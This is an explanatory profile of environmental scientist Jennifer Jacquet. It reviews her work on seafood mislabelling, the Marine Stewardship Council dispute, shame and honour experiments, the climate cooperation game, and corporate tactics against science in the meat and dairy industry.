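# Jennifer Jacquet: her career, research and public writing

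## Who is Jennifer Jacquet, and how did she come from fisheries research to Miami?

Jennifer Jacquet is an American environmental social scientist and a professor of environmental science and policy at the University of Miami. She studies problems in which many people, companies or countries depend on the same thing, such as a fish stock or a stable climate, and together damage it. She began with fisheries and later studied shame as a tool against companies, corporate campaigns against science, and the treatment of animals. She has written two books, *Is Shame Necessary?* (2015) and *The Playbook* (2022), and more than fifty peer-reviewed articles, according to her current biography.

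### From economics to fish

Jacquet trained in economics before she studied fisheries. Her *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) lists a B.A. in economics and environmental studies from Western Washington University (2002) and an M.S. in environmental economics from Cornell (2004). According to Disruptor Awards' profile *Jennifer Jacquet*, as a student she also volunteered for Sea Shepherd, a marine conservation group known for confronting whaling ships, and dived in the shark tank at the Vancouver Aquarium. She received her Ph.D. from the University of British Columbia in November 2009 with a dissertation called *Fish As Food in an Age of Globalization*.

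Her supervisor was the zoologist Daniel Pauly, who founded the Sea Around Us, a fisheries research project that the university ran with money from the Pew Charitable Trusts. Much of the project's work is estimating what boats actually catch, since official statistics leave a good deal out. Jacquet's work on the project included studies of sharks landed in Ecuador and of small-scale fishing in Mozambique and Tanzania.

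Overfishing is a standard example of a tragedy of the commons, in which each person's best choice for themselves ruins a resource they all share. Suppose ten boats fish one stock. An extra tonne earns the boat that lands it $1,000, but costs the fleet $3,000 in later catches because those fish never breed. The skipper who takes the tonne bears a tenth of that loss, $300, and comes out $700 ahead. Every skipper has the same incentive, but if all ten take an extra tonne, each gains $1,000 and loses $3,000. A skipper who holds back alone gives up $700 and still bears a share of the losses the other nine cause.

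Pauly's best-known idea, the "shifting baseline syndrome," explains how people can miss such a loss while it is happening. In 1995 he wrote that fisheries scientists tend to treat the stocks they knew at the start of their careers as the natural state. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and measures decline from there, so nobody remembers the whole loss. The historian George Dyson, introducing Jacquet's essay *Is Shame Necessary?* (2011), applied the phrase to species, saying that the baseline shifts as the industry fishes one out and moves on to the next. He credited Jacquet with the important addition that giving new names to what used to be "trash" fish helps explain how people eat their way through species as well as tonnage.

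### Renamed and mislabelled fish

Jacquet and Pauly (2008) made that case in detail in *Trade secrets*. Sellers rename unpopular fish to make them sound appetising, sometimes with official consent, and pass one species off as another to charge more. The slimehead became orange roughy in 1979, and a Californian fish merchant renamed the Patagonian toothfish Chilean sea bass. Between 1973 and 1981, the US National Marine Fisheries Service spent $8.5 million working out which "underutilized" species needed a better name.

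Outright fraud was the bigger problem. Several studies that Jacquet and Pauly collected found that 70 to 80 per cent of the "red snapper" sold in the United States was some other fish. In Florida, as much as 70 per cent of tested "grouper" was catfish, hake, tilapia or a similar substitute. Frozen catfish quadruples in value when it is sold as grouper.

Either way, shoppers can't tell that a species is scarce. When a species runs short, its price should rise or it should disappear from menus, and diners might then ask why. Selling a substitute under the old name prevents this. During a US moratorium on grouper fishing in 2004 and 2005, mislabelled fish kept up demand for grouper when the stock needed to recover. After the northern cod off Newfoundland collapsed, shops kept selling "cod", some of it sablefish labelled "black cod". Researchers have used restaurant menus from the 1850s onwards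 to estimate how plentiful sea animals once were, but Jacquet and Pauly thought today's menus would be useless for this.

In their abstract, they state in the present tense that more than a third of all fish in the United States are mislabelled, but the figure is based on older evidence. It comes from a government laboratory's tests from 1988 to 1997, in which 37 per cent of fish and 13 per cent of other seafood carried the wrong label, and a 1992 *Consumer Reports* article. *Bait and Switch* (2011), a report by the ocean conservation group Oceana, later listed the "more than one-third" and the laboratory's 37 per cent as separate findings, although both rest largely on the same tests. It also gave other researchers' lower estimate of one quarter.

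The same paper's estimate for salmon is weaker still. Jacquet and Pauly assumed that 15 per cent of the world's farmed salmon, or 212,250 tonnes, was sold as wild in 2006, and called this conservative because some investigations had found as much as 75 per cent. But the tests they cite were of salmon labelled "wild", and found that 15 per cent of it in Britain, and six fillets out of eight in New York, came from farms. These tests don't show what share of farmed salmon is sold as wild, which could be far smaller. The snapper and grouper results do not depend on this estimate.

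Jacquet and Pauly wanted a worldwide rule that all seafood be labelled with its species, country of origin and method of production, with fines large enough to hurt offenders financially. Two poachers who had sold American sturgeon caviar as Russian paid $17,375, less than 1 per cent of what they had made.

### What shoppers can do

False labels also undermine campaigns that ask shoppers to help save fish through what they buy. Jacquet and Pauly (2007) had reviewed these campaigns a year earlier in *The rise of seafood awareness campaigns in an era of collapsing fisheries*. Conservation groups and aquariums in North America and Europe were handing out wallet cards of good and bad fish, calling for boycotts and backing ecolabels, marks that tell buyers a product meets an environmental standard. They recommended tilapia, a farmed freshwater fish. Demand for it rose, and exporters in Ecuador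 began to sell South Pacific hake, a wild ocean fish, as tilapia. Jacquet (2007) opened with this example when she made the argument in *Consumers Alone Can't Save Our Fish*, an article for the Canadian online magazine The Tyee.

The most direct evidence came from the Monterey Bay Aquarium in California, itself a campaigner, which had distributed more than a million wallet cards when it studied their effect. Awareness had risen, but the aquarium found no overall change in the market and no fall in fishing for the species concerned. One reason is that Asia ate more than two-thirds of the world's seafood and few shoppers there chose fish on environmental grounds, so fish that Californians refused could still be sold elsewhere.

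Jacquet and Pauly did find successes, though governments contributed to the clearest ones. Swordfish recovered after American restaurants began taking it off their menus in 1998, but the United States also closed swordfish nursery areas to fishing in 2000, and worries about mercury may have cut demand. Another group, campaigning against Chilean sea bass, discovered that illegal catches were reaching shops before officials had cleared the paperwork, and it won a rule requiring importers to get approval before landing the fish. Jacquet and Pauly proposed a bumper sticker that read "Save the Oceans! Eat a Chicken." They concluded that citizens have the most influence when they vote for governments that shrink fishing fleets and enforce the rules. They cited whales, which owed their protection to public revulsion and an international moratorium.

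Parts of the argument are weaker than they seem. Americans' seafood consumption rose from 7.1 kilograms per person in 2002 to 7.5 in 2004, and pesticide use in California rose by 40 per cent between 1991 and 1998 despite organic labels. Neither figure shows what would have happened without the campaigns, and Jacquet and Pauly themselves complained that almost nobody had measured the effects afterwards. In *Conserving wild fish in a sea of market-based efforts* (2010), Jacquet, Hocevar and colleagues extended the review to a wider range of schemes.

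Jacquet's 2011 essay describes a supermarket chain that put coloured tags on its fish counter. Sales of green "best choice" fish rose by an average of 29 per cent a week and sales of yellow "proceed with caution" fish fell by 27 per cent, but sales of red "worst choice" fish did not change. The tags influenced some shoppers, but not those buying the most heavily overfished species. This was one of the results that turned Jacquet's attention from guilt towards shame.

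### The dispute over the Marine Stewardship Council

The best-established seafood ecolabel is the blue tick of the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC), a non-profit organisation in London. The conservation group WWF and Unilever, then one of the world's largest seafood retailers, founded the MSC in 1997. In *Trade secrets* Jacquet and Pauly still presented its system for tracing fish from boat to shop as a model for the world. Two years later they and four other marine scientists attacked its certificates in the journal *Nature*. Pauly and one of the four, Sidney Holt, had advised the MSC in its early days.

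Jacquet, Pauly and colleagues (2010), in *Seafood Stewardship in Crisis*, objected first to the MSC's certification process. A fishery that wants the label hires an accredited, for-profit firm to assess it. The assessment costs between $15,000 and $150,000 and each annual audit about $75,000, so a lenient firm can expect more customers and years of further fees. Opponents paid up to £15,000 to file a formal objection until August 2010, when the MSC cut the maximum to £5,000. A lawyer acting as adjudicator then decided whether the firm had made an error, but did not reassess the fishery. Jacquet told Aguilera (2010), in *Seafood Stewardship Questionable*, that much of what the MSC did had "turned against biology in favor of bureaucracy".

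They also objected to particular certificates among the 94 that the Marine Stewardship Council (MSC) had granted by then. The largest covered pollock in the eastern Bering Sea, with a catch of a million tonnes a year, where the spawning stock had fallen by 64 per cent between 2004 and 2009. Pacific hake had been certified in 2009 after declining 89 per cent from its peak in the 1980s. The MSC replied that pollock numbers rise and fall naturally and were moving around the target level, and that managers adjusted the catch to match. It said the critics had measured the hake decline from the highest stock ever recorded, 4.6 million tonnes in 1984.

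Pauly's baselines become a practical problem here. A fluctuating stock will look like a disaster if it is measured from its record high, and a ruined stock may look fine if it is measured from last year. The two percentages can't settle the matter without an estimate of how the stock would have changed had there been no fishing, which neither the article nor the reply gives.

Much of the dispute is about what an MSC certificate should mean. Assessors score a fishery on 31 indicators, and it fails if any score is below 60. A fishery with a stock score between 60 and 80 gets the label on condition that it reaches 80 within a set time. The MSC considers a stock sustainable at 60 and treats the higher target as extra caution. Jacquet and her colleagues wanted fisheries certified only after they had shown they were sustainable, and they read the MSC's wording on depleted stocks as giving fisheries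 credit for a recovery that had not yet happened.

They would also have denied certification to fisheries that supply fishmeal or use the more destructive kinds of bottom trawl. They noted that much of the catch from the newly certified Antarctic krill fishery went to feed farmed fish, pigs and chickens. The MSC replied that it judges outcomes in the sea, regardless of the gear used or what the catch feeds, and that boats took less than 1 per cent of the krill. It defended its peer review and objections procedure at length, but did not answer the criticism that fisheries pay the firms that assess them.

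Critics could also point to an interest on the article's side. The website Saving Seafood reposted the reply under a heading that described the article as Pew's. The Pew Charitable Trusts funded the Sea Around Us, and the article names the Pew Environment Group among those protesting MSC decisions. However, the six signatories wrote as scientists, and their case depends on the stock data and the rules.

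Jacquet returned to the subject with a larger sample in *A review of formal objections to Marine Stewardship Council fisheries certifications* (Christian, Ainley and colleagues, 2013), on which she was corresponding author. The paper called the MSC's principles "too lenient and discretionary". According to WholeFoods Magazine, it covered all 19 formal objections in the MSC's history, which concerned 12 per cent of the MSC's fisheries but 35 per cent of its certified seafood by weight. Only one objection, against mackerel from the Faroe Islands, had succeeded. The low success rate could mean that the certificates were sound or that the adjudicators were considering too narrow a question. The MSC had said in 2010 that some failed objections still lowered a fishery's scores and led to new conditions. In 2020 Jacquet co-wrote another critical study, which contrasted the small boats in the MSC's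 publicity with the large fisheries it mostly certifies.

### New York and Miami

By the time the *Nature* article came out, Jacquet had finished her doctorate and stayed on in Vancouver. She held a postdoctoral post at the Sea Around Us from November 2009 and a second one, in the university's mathematics department, from November 2010, both until August 2012. The second post was part of her work with mathematicians there and biologists at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, with whom she ran experimental games on honour and shame. She also tested whether pictures of eyes on the washroom wall of a café in Bellingham, Washington, made people wash their hands more. Dyson remembered her coming in twice a week to refill the soap dispensers. She also wrote a blog called Guilty Planet for *Scientific American*, according to the profile *Jennifer Jacquet* by To the Best of Our Knowledge.

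New York University hired Jacquet in September 2012 as a clinical assistant professor of environmental studies. She became an assistant professor in 2014 and an associate professor in 2019. From September 2018 she was deputy director of the university's Center for Environmental and Animal Protection, and by early 2022 she also directed XE, its programme in experimental humanities and social engagement, according to the Helix Center's profile *Jennifer Jacquet*.

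She won her main prizes in these years. She received a Sloan research fellowship in 2015, worth $50,000, and a Pew fellowship in marine conservation in 2016, worth $150,000. That year the US Agency for International Development also gave her a $10,000 prize and then an $83,000 grand prize in its Wildlife Crime Tech Challenge, a competition for technology to combat wildlife trafficking.

The date of Jacquet's move to Miami is less certain. Her biography lists her time at New York University as ending in 2022 but gives no starting date for the Miami post. An undated profile by Compassion in World Farming, an animal welfare charity, lists her as both an associate professor in New York and a visiting professor in Miami, and the Climate Social Science Network's page *Jennifer Jacquet* also names both universities. She most likely went to Miami as a visiting professor while she still held the New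 York post, and took the permanent position afterwards. The University of Miami's *Environmental Science and Policy* faculty list now shows her as a full professor at the Rosenstiel School of Marine, Atmospheric, and Earth Science.

She is also associate research director of the Climate Social Science Network, which is based at Brown University and connects scholars who study the politics of climate change. She remains on the executive committee of the animal protection centre in New York and the advisory board of the Sea Around Us.

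## Can shame make people and companies cooperate?

Jacquet thinks shame can make people and companies cooperate, but she wants campaigners to aim it at companies and governments and to treat it as a stopgap until laws address the problem. She made this case in her 2011 essay and developed it in the book *Is Shame Necessary?* (2015). She and her colleagues also published two experiments, one on the threat of shame (2011) and one on how people treat future benefits (2013).

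### Guilt, shame and shaming

In the essay, Jacquet defines guilt as a feeling set off by a person's own standards. Shame comes from a group's standards, and people feel it only in relation to others. A diner who believes that eating an endangered fish is wrong may feel guilty eating it alone, while one who sees nothing wrong with it may still feel shame if the rest of the table disapproves.

Shaming means exposing someone to public disapproval, whether or not they feel ashamed. Jacquet told Shelf Awareness (2015), a book trade newsletter, that she was mainly interested in punishment. Guilt is self-punishment, while shaming needs an audience, real or imagined.

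In *Shaming At Scale*, a talk for the website Edge, Jacquet (2014) also distinguished shaming, which exposes only the worst offenders, from transparency, which exposes everybody. California, for example, publishes the names of its 500 worst tax debtors. A transparent system would publish everyone's tax payments, which she thought most people would hate.

### Why she aims at institutions

In her 2011 essay, Jacquet starts by arguing that guilt is weak because it moves only people who already hold the value in question. She uses this to explain why the supermarket's coloured tags left sales of "worst choice" fish unchanged. She adds that guilt works on one person at a time, which is too slow for a large and urgent problem.

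An institution can't feel guilt because it has no conscience, but it does have a reputation. At the World Economic Forum in 2004, leading chief executives ranked brand reputation above financial performance as a measure of success. Jacquet concluded that campaigners should direct pressure upwards at institutions, an approach she called "vertical agitation".

Jacquet's example is water use in Santa Fe, New Mexico, where a local newspaper in 2008 named the ten households and ten commercial users that consumed the most. The top household used 21 times the average. The top commercial user, the city itself, used 195 times as much as that household, or as much as 4,095 average households. If the city cut its use by just 1 per cent, it would save as much water as 41 average households use, while bringing the top household down to the average would save only as much as 20 use. The figures show where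 the largest savings are possible, but Jacquet gives none on whether the list led anyone to use less.

An institution can't feel shame either, which leaves an obvious gap in the argument. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier raised this after Jacquet's Edge talk, asking why Congress would respond if no single member felt ashamed. She answered that shaming might not work through an emotion, and that targets may instead fear losing resources later or facing a harsher punishment. That answer resolves the problem, but it makes shaming a matter of reputation and money, and a company with loyal customers or no competitors may have little to fear.

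### How good are her examples?

The clearest corporate case in the essay is Trader Joe's, an American grocery chain that had ignored Greenpeace's requests to stop selling unsustainable seafood. Greenpeace then organised demonstrations and singing-fish telephone calls at the chain's stores across the country. Trader Joe's dropped several overfished species and promised to sell only sustainable seafood by the end of 2012. In an essay for the bookseller Powell's, Jacquet reported that the chain's seafood score rose from 2 out of 10 in 2008 to 7 in 2014, which moved it from 15th to 4th among 26 retailers. Greenpeace compiles that ranking, so it is not an independent measure of the campaign's effect.

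Her figure from Los Angeles has not held up. In 1998 the county began making restaurants display a hygiene grade of A, B or C, and she writes in the essay that this "apparently" led to a 20 per cent fall in hospital admissions for food-borne illness. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the claim with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades came in. Illness then fell in other southern counties too, although these had not changed their grading.

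Restaurant grades are a poor example of shaming because every restaurant has to show one. Jacquet, Hauert and colleagues classed them as transparency in *Could shame and honor save cooperation?* (2012). The US government's public inventory of toxic releases is a similar case. Releases of 330 chemicals fell by 45 per cent between 1988 and 1995, but without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of the fall came from publicity rather than new rules or cheaper technology.

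The essay also cites an honesty box in a university coffee room in Newcastle, where people paid nearly three times as much in weeks when a picture of human eyes hung above it. *Artificial surveillance cues do not increase generosity* (Northover, Pedersen and colleagues, 2017) reports that finding from the pooled results of many such experiments. Jacquet had already grown cautious by 2014, when she said that the effect of being watched wears off after about 12 months if no real punishment follows.

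Her talk drew on better evidence, from a set of American voting experiments. Researchers sent people their own and their neighbours' voting records and promised an updated version after the next election. Jacquet said this raised turnout by eight or nine per cent, whereas a mailing normally raises it by no more than one. The researchers also planned to print names in the newspaper, but dropped the plan because so many people rang up angry. She concluded that shaming can be very effective and still be unacceptable.

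### The 2011 experiment

Jacquet's test used a public goods game, in which players choose how much of their money to give to a pot that benefits the group. For *Shame and honour drive cooperation* (2011), Jacquet, Hauert and colleagues recruited 180 first-year science students at the University of British Columbia and divided them into 30 groups of six. Each student started with 12 Canadian dollars. In each of 12 rounds, students could give $1 or keep it, and the experimenters then doubled the pot and split it equally among the six.

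Each dollar a player gave therefore returned only 33 cents to that player. Each player would leave with $24 if everyone gave in every round and $12 if nobody gave. But a player who gave nothing while the other five gave everything would leave with $32.

The students sat in separate cubicles and played under the names of obscure Greek gods. A screen showed what each pseudonym had given. In ten groups, the experimenters announced at the start that after round 10 they would reveal the two least generous players, who would write their real names on a board under the words "I donated least". In another ten, the two most generous players would write theirs under "I donated most". Everyone in the remaining ten groups stayed anonymous. All six members of a group came from the same class, so they knew they would meet again.

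| Treatment | Average given per group in rounds 1–10 (maximum $60) | Standard deviation | Difference from control | Average given in round 12 by exposed players (maximum $1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shame | $33.80 | $13.60 | +53% | $0.15 |
| Honour | $32.60 | $6.60 | +48% | $0.55 |
| Control | $22.10 | $9.40 | | |

Both differences are statistically significant (p = 0.038 for shame and 0.010 for honour), but with ten groups per treatment the size of the effect is uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for shame, calculated from the published averages and spreads, runs from under $1 to almost $23 per group. Giving still declined from round to round in all three treatments.

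The threat of exposure raised giving across the group, not mainly among the stingiest players. Even the players who escaped exposure in the shame groups gave more than the four most generous players in each control group. The two who ended up at the board had given $3 each on average over ten rounds, which was not significantly more than the $2.40 given by the least generous players in the honour groups, who faced no such threat. In a survey afterwards, one player reported trying to "donate as little as possible without being exposed", and another reported tossing a coin.

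Honour raised giving by about as much as shame, though the researchers had expected shame to work better, and its effect varied less between groups. After the names came out, giving held up in the honour groups but fell significantly in the shame groups. Jacquet and her colleagues took the drop as a sign that the threat of being shamed had made people give more.

In his slides on the experiments, *Honour, Shame and Climate Change*, Hauert (2015) went further and concluded that individuals "live up to expectations". The data on individuals only weakly support this. The shamed players were by definition those who had given least, so they would probably have given less than the honoured players in round 12 even if nobody had learned their names.

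The experiment also leaves open whether shame or exposure alone made the difference. Jacquet and colleagues did not measure whether anyone felt ashamed. They noted that three earlier experiments, which revealed every player's identity, had raised giving by 40 to 98 per cent, though under different rules. They proposed a further test in which the experimenters would expose two players at random. The players were also students who would see each other in class the next week, so the result provides little direct evidence of how a company responds to strangers.

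### The climate game

Countries that cut emissions pay now, but most of the benefit goes to people who are not yet born. Jacquet's next experiment, reported in *Intra- and intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (Jacquet, Hagel and colleagues, 2013), tested how much this delay weakens cooperation in a group.

They again used groups of six. Each player had €40 and in each of ten rounds could put €0, €2 or €4 into a "climate account", which paid for a newspaper advertisement about climate change. The group had to collect €120, or €20 a head. If it succeeded, each player earned a €45 bonus. If it failed, they had a 90 per cent chance of losing the bonus. One set of groups would get the bonus the next day and another set after seven weeks. For the remaining groups, the experimenters would spend it on planting oak trees.

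| When the bonus arrives | Groups reaching €120 | Average collected |
|---|---|---|
| Next day | 7 of 10 | €108 |
| After seven weeks | 4 of 11 | €83 |
| As oak trees | 0 of 11 | €57 |

The group counts come from Hauert's slides. The averages come from the Max Planck Society's press release, *People don't put a high value on climate protection* (2013), which gives the seven-week result as four groups out of ten. The release also said that people become less cooperative when a reward is a few weeks away. The experiment did not establish this, because the difference between the next-day and seven-week groups was not significant (p = 0.19). The result for the oak trees was much clearer (p = 0.0005).

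But the oak trees changed who received the benefit as well as when. In the next-day game, a player who gives a fair share in a successful group ends up with €65, the €20 left over plus the €45 bonus. That is more than the €44.50 each player can expect if nobody gives anything, which includes a one in ten chance of keeping the bonus. With the trees, the fair-share player leaves with €20 and a player who gives nothing leaves with €40. Players were asked both to wait for a benefit and to give it to someone else. That is a fair model of climate change, but the experiment can't separate impatience from reluctance to give to others.

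Jacquet found some encouragement in the results of *Delayed Gratification Hurts Climate Change Cooperation* (2013). One of the tree-planting groups collected €116, although all the players were anonymous and could not punish, reward, shame or honour one another. She expected that allowing these actions would raise contributions, but the experiment did not test this.

*Activating the legacy motive mitigates intergenerational discounting in the climate game* (2020), by Hurlstone, Price and colleagues, confirmed the main finding and identified another way to raise giving. In the experiment, 180 people at the University of Western Australia played the game. Nine out of ten groups reached the target when the bonus was paid the next day, but only two out of ten did when it went towards planting trees. In another ten tree-planting groups, players read three short passages during the game, one each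 on their own death, the helplessness of future generations and the sacrifices of Allied soldiers in the Second World War. Seven of these groups reached the target.

This weakens the press release's conclusion that people need short-term material rewards before they will protect the climate. But the passages told players outright that they had a duty to act, so some may have done what they thought the researchers wanted. Manfred Milinski, a co-author of both of Jacquet's experiments, studied a newer game with Stefania Innocenti. They found that even repeated climate damage did not reliably make groups cooperate more, as the Max Planck Society's *‘Extortionate’ free riders undermine climate protection* describes.

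### When shaming works

The 2015 book opens with Sam LaBudde, an activist who took a job on a tuna boat in the 1980s and secretly filmed dolphins dying in its nets. Jacquet, then a child, persuaded her family to boycott canned tuna, and went back to eating it once "dolphin-safe" labels appeared. She later decided that such labels had soothed shoppers' consciences and drawn attention away from the industry. The book then sets out seven conditions for effective shaming, which Farnam Street's *The Positive Side of Shame* summarises:

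1. The audience cares about the offence, as non-smokers do when they breathe other people's smoke.
2. There is a big gap between what the target does and what the audience expects.
3. Formal punishment is missing.
4. The target cares what its critics think. An organic grocer will mind criticism of its meat more than a fast-food chain will.
5. The audience trusts the critics.
6. The critics choose targets where change would do the most good. Jacquet cites research tracing nearly two-thirds of historic carbon dioxide and methane emissions to 90 corporations.
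7. The critics act carefully and consistently. A yearly list of the worst polluters gives companies time to improve before the next one.

California's list of tax debtors meets most of these conditions. It names only the worst offenders. The state can seize their second homes and luxury cars but, according to Jacquet, can't send them to prison. The state writes to debtors six months before it publishes their names, so they can still pay and stay off the list. Jacquet put the money recovered at $340 million and the running cost at $180,000 a year. Some of those debtors would presumably have paid anyway.

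The conditions are sensible advice, but they are hard to test. The fourth is close to circular, since it nearly amounts to the claim that shaming works on targets who respond to shaming. Campaigners usually can't know beforehand how much a company cares, and they can always blame a failed campaign on an overlooked condition.

Jacquet's favourite international case shows how hard it is to tell whether shaming caused a change. She said that Amnesty International's campaign against the execution of juvenile offenders in the United States had worked, because the law changed in 2005. The Supreme Court made that change in *Roper v. Simmons*. The justices mentioned world opinion but said that it did not control their decision.

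She acknowledges three limits of shaming in the 2011 essay. Shame works badly in one-off encounters, where the offender will never see the audience again. It fails when the public can't tell who did what, as when the energy company Enron hid billions of dollars of debt in hundreds of shell firms, and the bank Lehman Brothers moved risky investments to a smaller firm that it partly owned. Some people feel no shame, and others will put up with it if the money is good enough.

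For that last reason, Jacquet still wanted formal punishment. Shame did not end slavery or child labour, she wrote, and it did not stop companies making the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. This is slightly at odds with the third condition, that shaming works best where formal punishment is missing. She answers that shaming fills the gap until governments act.

### Objections

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that the state has a duty to protect its citizens from insults to their dignity, and that shaming them violates this duty. Jacquet largely agrees. She said she did not want the state to shame individuals, and that institutions are better targets because corporations and governments don't have human dignity and people can join or leave them. But in the same discussion she called California's list, which is a case of a state shaming individuals, "perfectly acceptable". She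 allowed that shaming individuals is sometimes warranted, but gave no clear rule for when.

Shield (2023), in *How Should We Respond to Shame?*, makes a broader case against shaming people. Shield argues that guilt is about something a person did, while shame condemns the whole person, including the parts that did nothing wrong, and so does psychological damage even to people who deserve criticism. Psychologists have found some support for this. Studies have linked shame to anger, denial and attacks on the accuser, although others have found that it can motivate good behaviour, according to Scientific American's *Put to Shame—and Better for It*. These objections apply to shaming a company only where its staff are shamed too.

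The effect of shaming also depends on who does it. Jacquet presents it as a tool that the weak can use against the strong. Karen Adkins, in *When Shaming Is Shameful* (2020), examines two cases in which feminists shamed people online and became targets themselves. Shaming requires the authority to speak for a wider community and an audience willing to listen. People on the margins often have neither, so shaming may be least reliable for those who need it most. Jacquet recognises the problem in her fifth condition, that the audience must trust the source, but this doesn't help a critic whom the audience distrusts out of prejudice.

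Another objection, which the psychologist Fiery Cushman raised with Jacquet at Edge, is that praise might work as well as shame and cause less misery. Her 2011 results support him, since honour worked about as well as shame. She accepted that he was probably right about individuals, but answered that human dignity does not apply in the same way to a corporation or to Congress. Earlier in the discussion she had said that nobody would celebrate people for paying their taxes. The neuroscientist Molly Crockett then mentioned the economist Roland Bénabou's rule that praise works better while good behaviour is rare and shaming works better once it is common. Jacquet replied that the type of problem also matters, since praising a few countries for cutting emissions achieves little if the rest do not cut theirs.

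Reviewers were divided on Jacquet's book *Is Shame Necessary?* Kirkus gave it a starred review and called it "intellectually stimulating", while The Telegraph ran Robert Douglas-Fairhurst's review under the headline "daring but lopsided".

The hardest questions were about the internet, where shaming takes almost no effort and anyone can start it. The psychologist David Pizarro told Jacquet that strangers can shame a person over something that most of society does not think is wrong, and asked whether people should give up shaming altogether. She agreed that this was frightening, but could not see how a law against it would work without restricting free speech and activism. She compared shaming to antibiotics, which become less effective when people overuse them. Attention is limited, so shaming people over trivial things leaves less attention for serious offenders. She wanted people to use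 shaming only as a last resort, and mostly against groups.

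## How does she say companies resist regulation, and what is her evidence on meat and dairy?

Jacquet argues that companies in very different industries respond to damaging science in the same four ways. They deny that there is a problem, deny that their product causes it, attack the people who point it out, and oppose the policies that would fix it. She set out this pattern in *The Playbook* (2022), and much of her research on it concerns meat and dairy. Her studies show that the American beef industry paid for research and publicity to defend its products, but the evidence that this changed policy is weaker.

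### A manual for denying science

*The Playbook* is a satire written as a handbook for tobacco, oil and pharmaceutical executives, in which a fictional adviser uses real cases. According to Penguin, its publisher, the advice includes how to recruit an academic "expert" with flexible principles. The Helix Center describes the book as "epistolary non-fiction" that makes the business case for denying science.

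A company can profit from denial even if it only delays regulation. Suppose a product earns $100 million a year and a regulator is ready to ban it. If a campaign costing $10 million a year delays the ban for five years, the company ends up $450 million better off, even if the product is then banned.

Companies have used all four tactics on climate change. Oil and gas companies supported people who denied that the climate was changing, and they also disputed the cause. The Global Climate Coalition, a lobby group for oil, coal and car companies, told lawmakers in the early 1990s that the role of greenhouse gases was "not well understood", although its own scientific advisers wrote in 1995 that the basic science could not be denied. Jacquet's example of an attack on the messenger is the case of Jane Mayer, a *New Yorker* journalist who had investigated the Koch brothers, the owners of an oil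 and chemicals company. The brothers hired a former New York City police commissioner to look for damaging information about her, according to the Publishers Weekly review of *The Playbook*. Oil companies fought climate policy by hiring economists who routinely inflated the cost of cutting emissions.

Historians had already told much of this story. *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, followed a small group of scientists who defended tobacco and later cast doubt on climate change. Jacquet adds that almost any company can use the same methods. A review excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *‘Science-denial playbook’* (2022) calls denial "industry agnostic". In *The animal agriculture industry, US universities, and the obstruction of climate understanding*, Morris and Jacquet (2024) place Jacquet's book among works that infer a general rule from particular cases.

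The cases this method relies on are mostly those of companies that got caught, so they can't show how often companies behave this way or how often the tactics fail. Honest critics also dispute evidence, question their opponents' competence and oppose policies. Jacquet did so herself when she attacked the Marine Stewardship Council's certificates and pointed out who paid its assessors. A company's opposition becomes deceptive when it hides its funding or denies in public what it accepts in private, and proving that usually takes internal documents. The satire blurs this distinction because its narrator always knows that the science is right, while a real executive may believe the company's objections.

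### The 35 largest companies

*The climate responsibilities of industrial meat and dairy producers* (Lazarus, McDermid and Jacquet, 2021) examined 35 of the world's largest meat and dairy companies. It compared emissions estimates from GRAIN, a non-profit that campaigns for small farmers, with the pledges the companies' home countries had made under the Paris Agreement. About half the companies were not measuring their own climate impact, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists, so the researchers had to rely on outside estimates.

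The companies were headquartered in 16 countries, only seven of which mentioned animal agriculture in their pledges. A research brief by CEAP (2021), the New York animal protection centre where Jacquet was deputy director, highlighted New Zealand and Switzerland. Neither country mentioned livestock in its pledge, although the study predicted that animal agriculture would account for more than 100 per cent of each country's future emissions.

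A company's share can exceed 100 per cent because the study compared its projected emissions, including those of its suppliers abroad, with the total that its home country had promised not to exceed. Nestlé is based in Switzerland but buys milk all over the world, so its figure shows how large the company is relative to the Swiss target but is a poor measure of emissions from Swiss cows.

The researchers also answered 20 yes-or-no questions about the ten American companies' reporting, commitments and political influence, and concluded that all ten had contributed to efforts to undermine climate policy. According to the researchers' Verfassungsblog essay *Exxon Knew. Did Big Beef, too?* (2025), eight had lobbied on climate issues between 2000 and 2019. Trade groups had spent roughly $200 million on lobbying since 2000. Only part of that went to climate lobbying, but every year they lobbied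 on matters such as emissions trading and the Clean Air Act. The yes-or-no questions don't distinguish companies that did a little from those that did a lot.

The industry rejects the idea that it is a major cause of warming. Jerry Bohn, then head of the National Cattlemen's Beef Association (NCBA), the main trade group for American cattle producers, wrote in 2021 that "beef is being painted as a villain". The same year the NCBA set a goal to "demonstrate climate neutrality" by 2040.

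### The university experts

In 2006 the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) published *Livestock's Long Shadow*, the first global estimate of emissions from farmed animals. It estimated them at 7.1 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, which was 18 per cent of the world total and more than transport produced. Morris and Jacquet traced the American industry's response through tax filings, CVs, press coverage and public records requests.

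They focused on two academics and their centres. Frank Mitloehner runs the CLEAR Center at the University of California, Davis. His former student Kimberly Stackhouse-Lawson runs AgNext at Colorado State University, and was previously chief sustainability officer at JBS USA, part of the world's largest meat company.

In 2009 the Beef Checkoff, a marketing programme funded by cattle producers, gave Mitloehner $26,000 to assess the environmental effects of livestock. In their paper, he and two colleagues did not dispute the FAO's evidence. They objected that the FAO had counted emissions from the whole life cycle of meat but only direct emissions from transport, and one of the FAO report's authors accepted this objection. They also pointed out that livestock's share of emissions is much smaller in the United States than worldwide.

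That second point is correct but easy to misread. If two countries' herds each emit 20 million tonnes, but one country emits 500 million tonnes in total and the other 100 million, livestock's share is 4 per cent in the first and 20 per cent in the second. The herds do the same damage, and the shares differ only because the first country burns more fuel.

The university's press release, titled "Don't Blame Cows for Climate Change", quoted Mitloehner as saying that people could cut emissions, "but not by consuming less meat and milk". The paper contains neither that claim nor any research to support it. The release disclosed the Checkoff's money, but the paper and most newspapers did not. Publications mentioned Mitloehner about six times a year from 2004 to 2009 and 59 times in 2010.

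Mitloehner's 2021 CV lists about $5.5 million in industry research funding since 2002, 46 per cent of his total, and Morris and Jacquet found other industry grants that it omits. The largest grant was $4 million from the drug company Eli Lilly, which then owned an animal health business. In 2023, Morris and Jacquet searched a database of his papers and found none since 2012 that acknowledged Eli Lilly or the animal health business.

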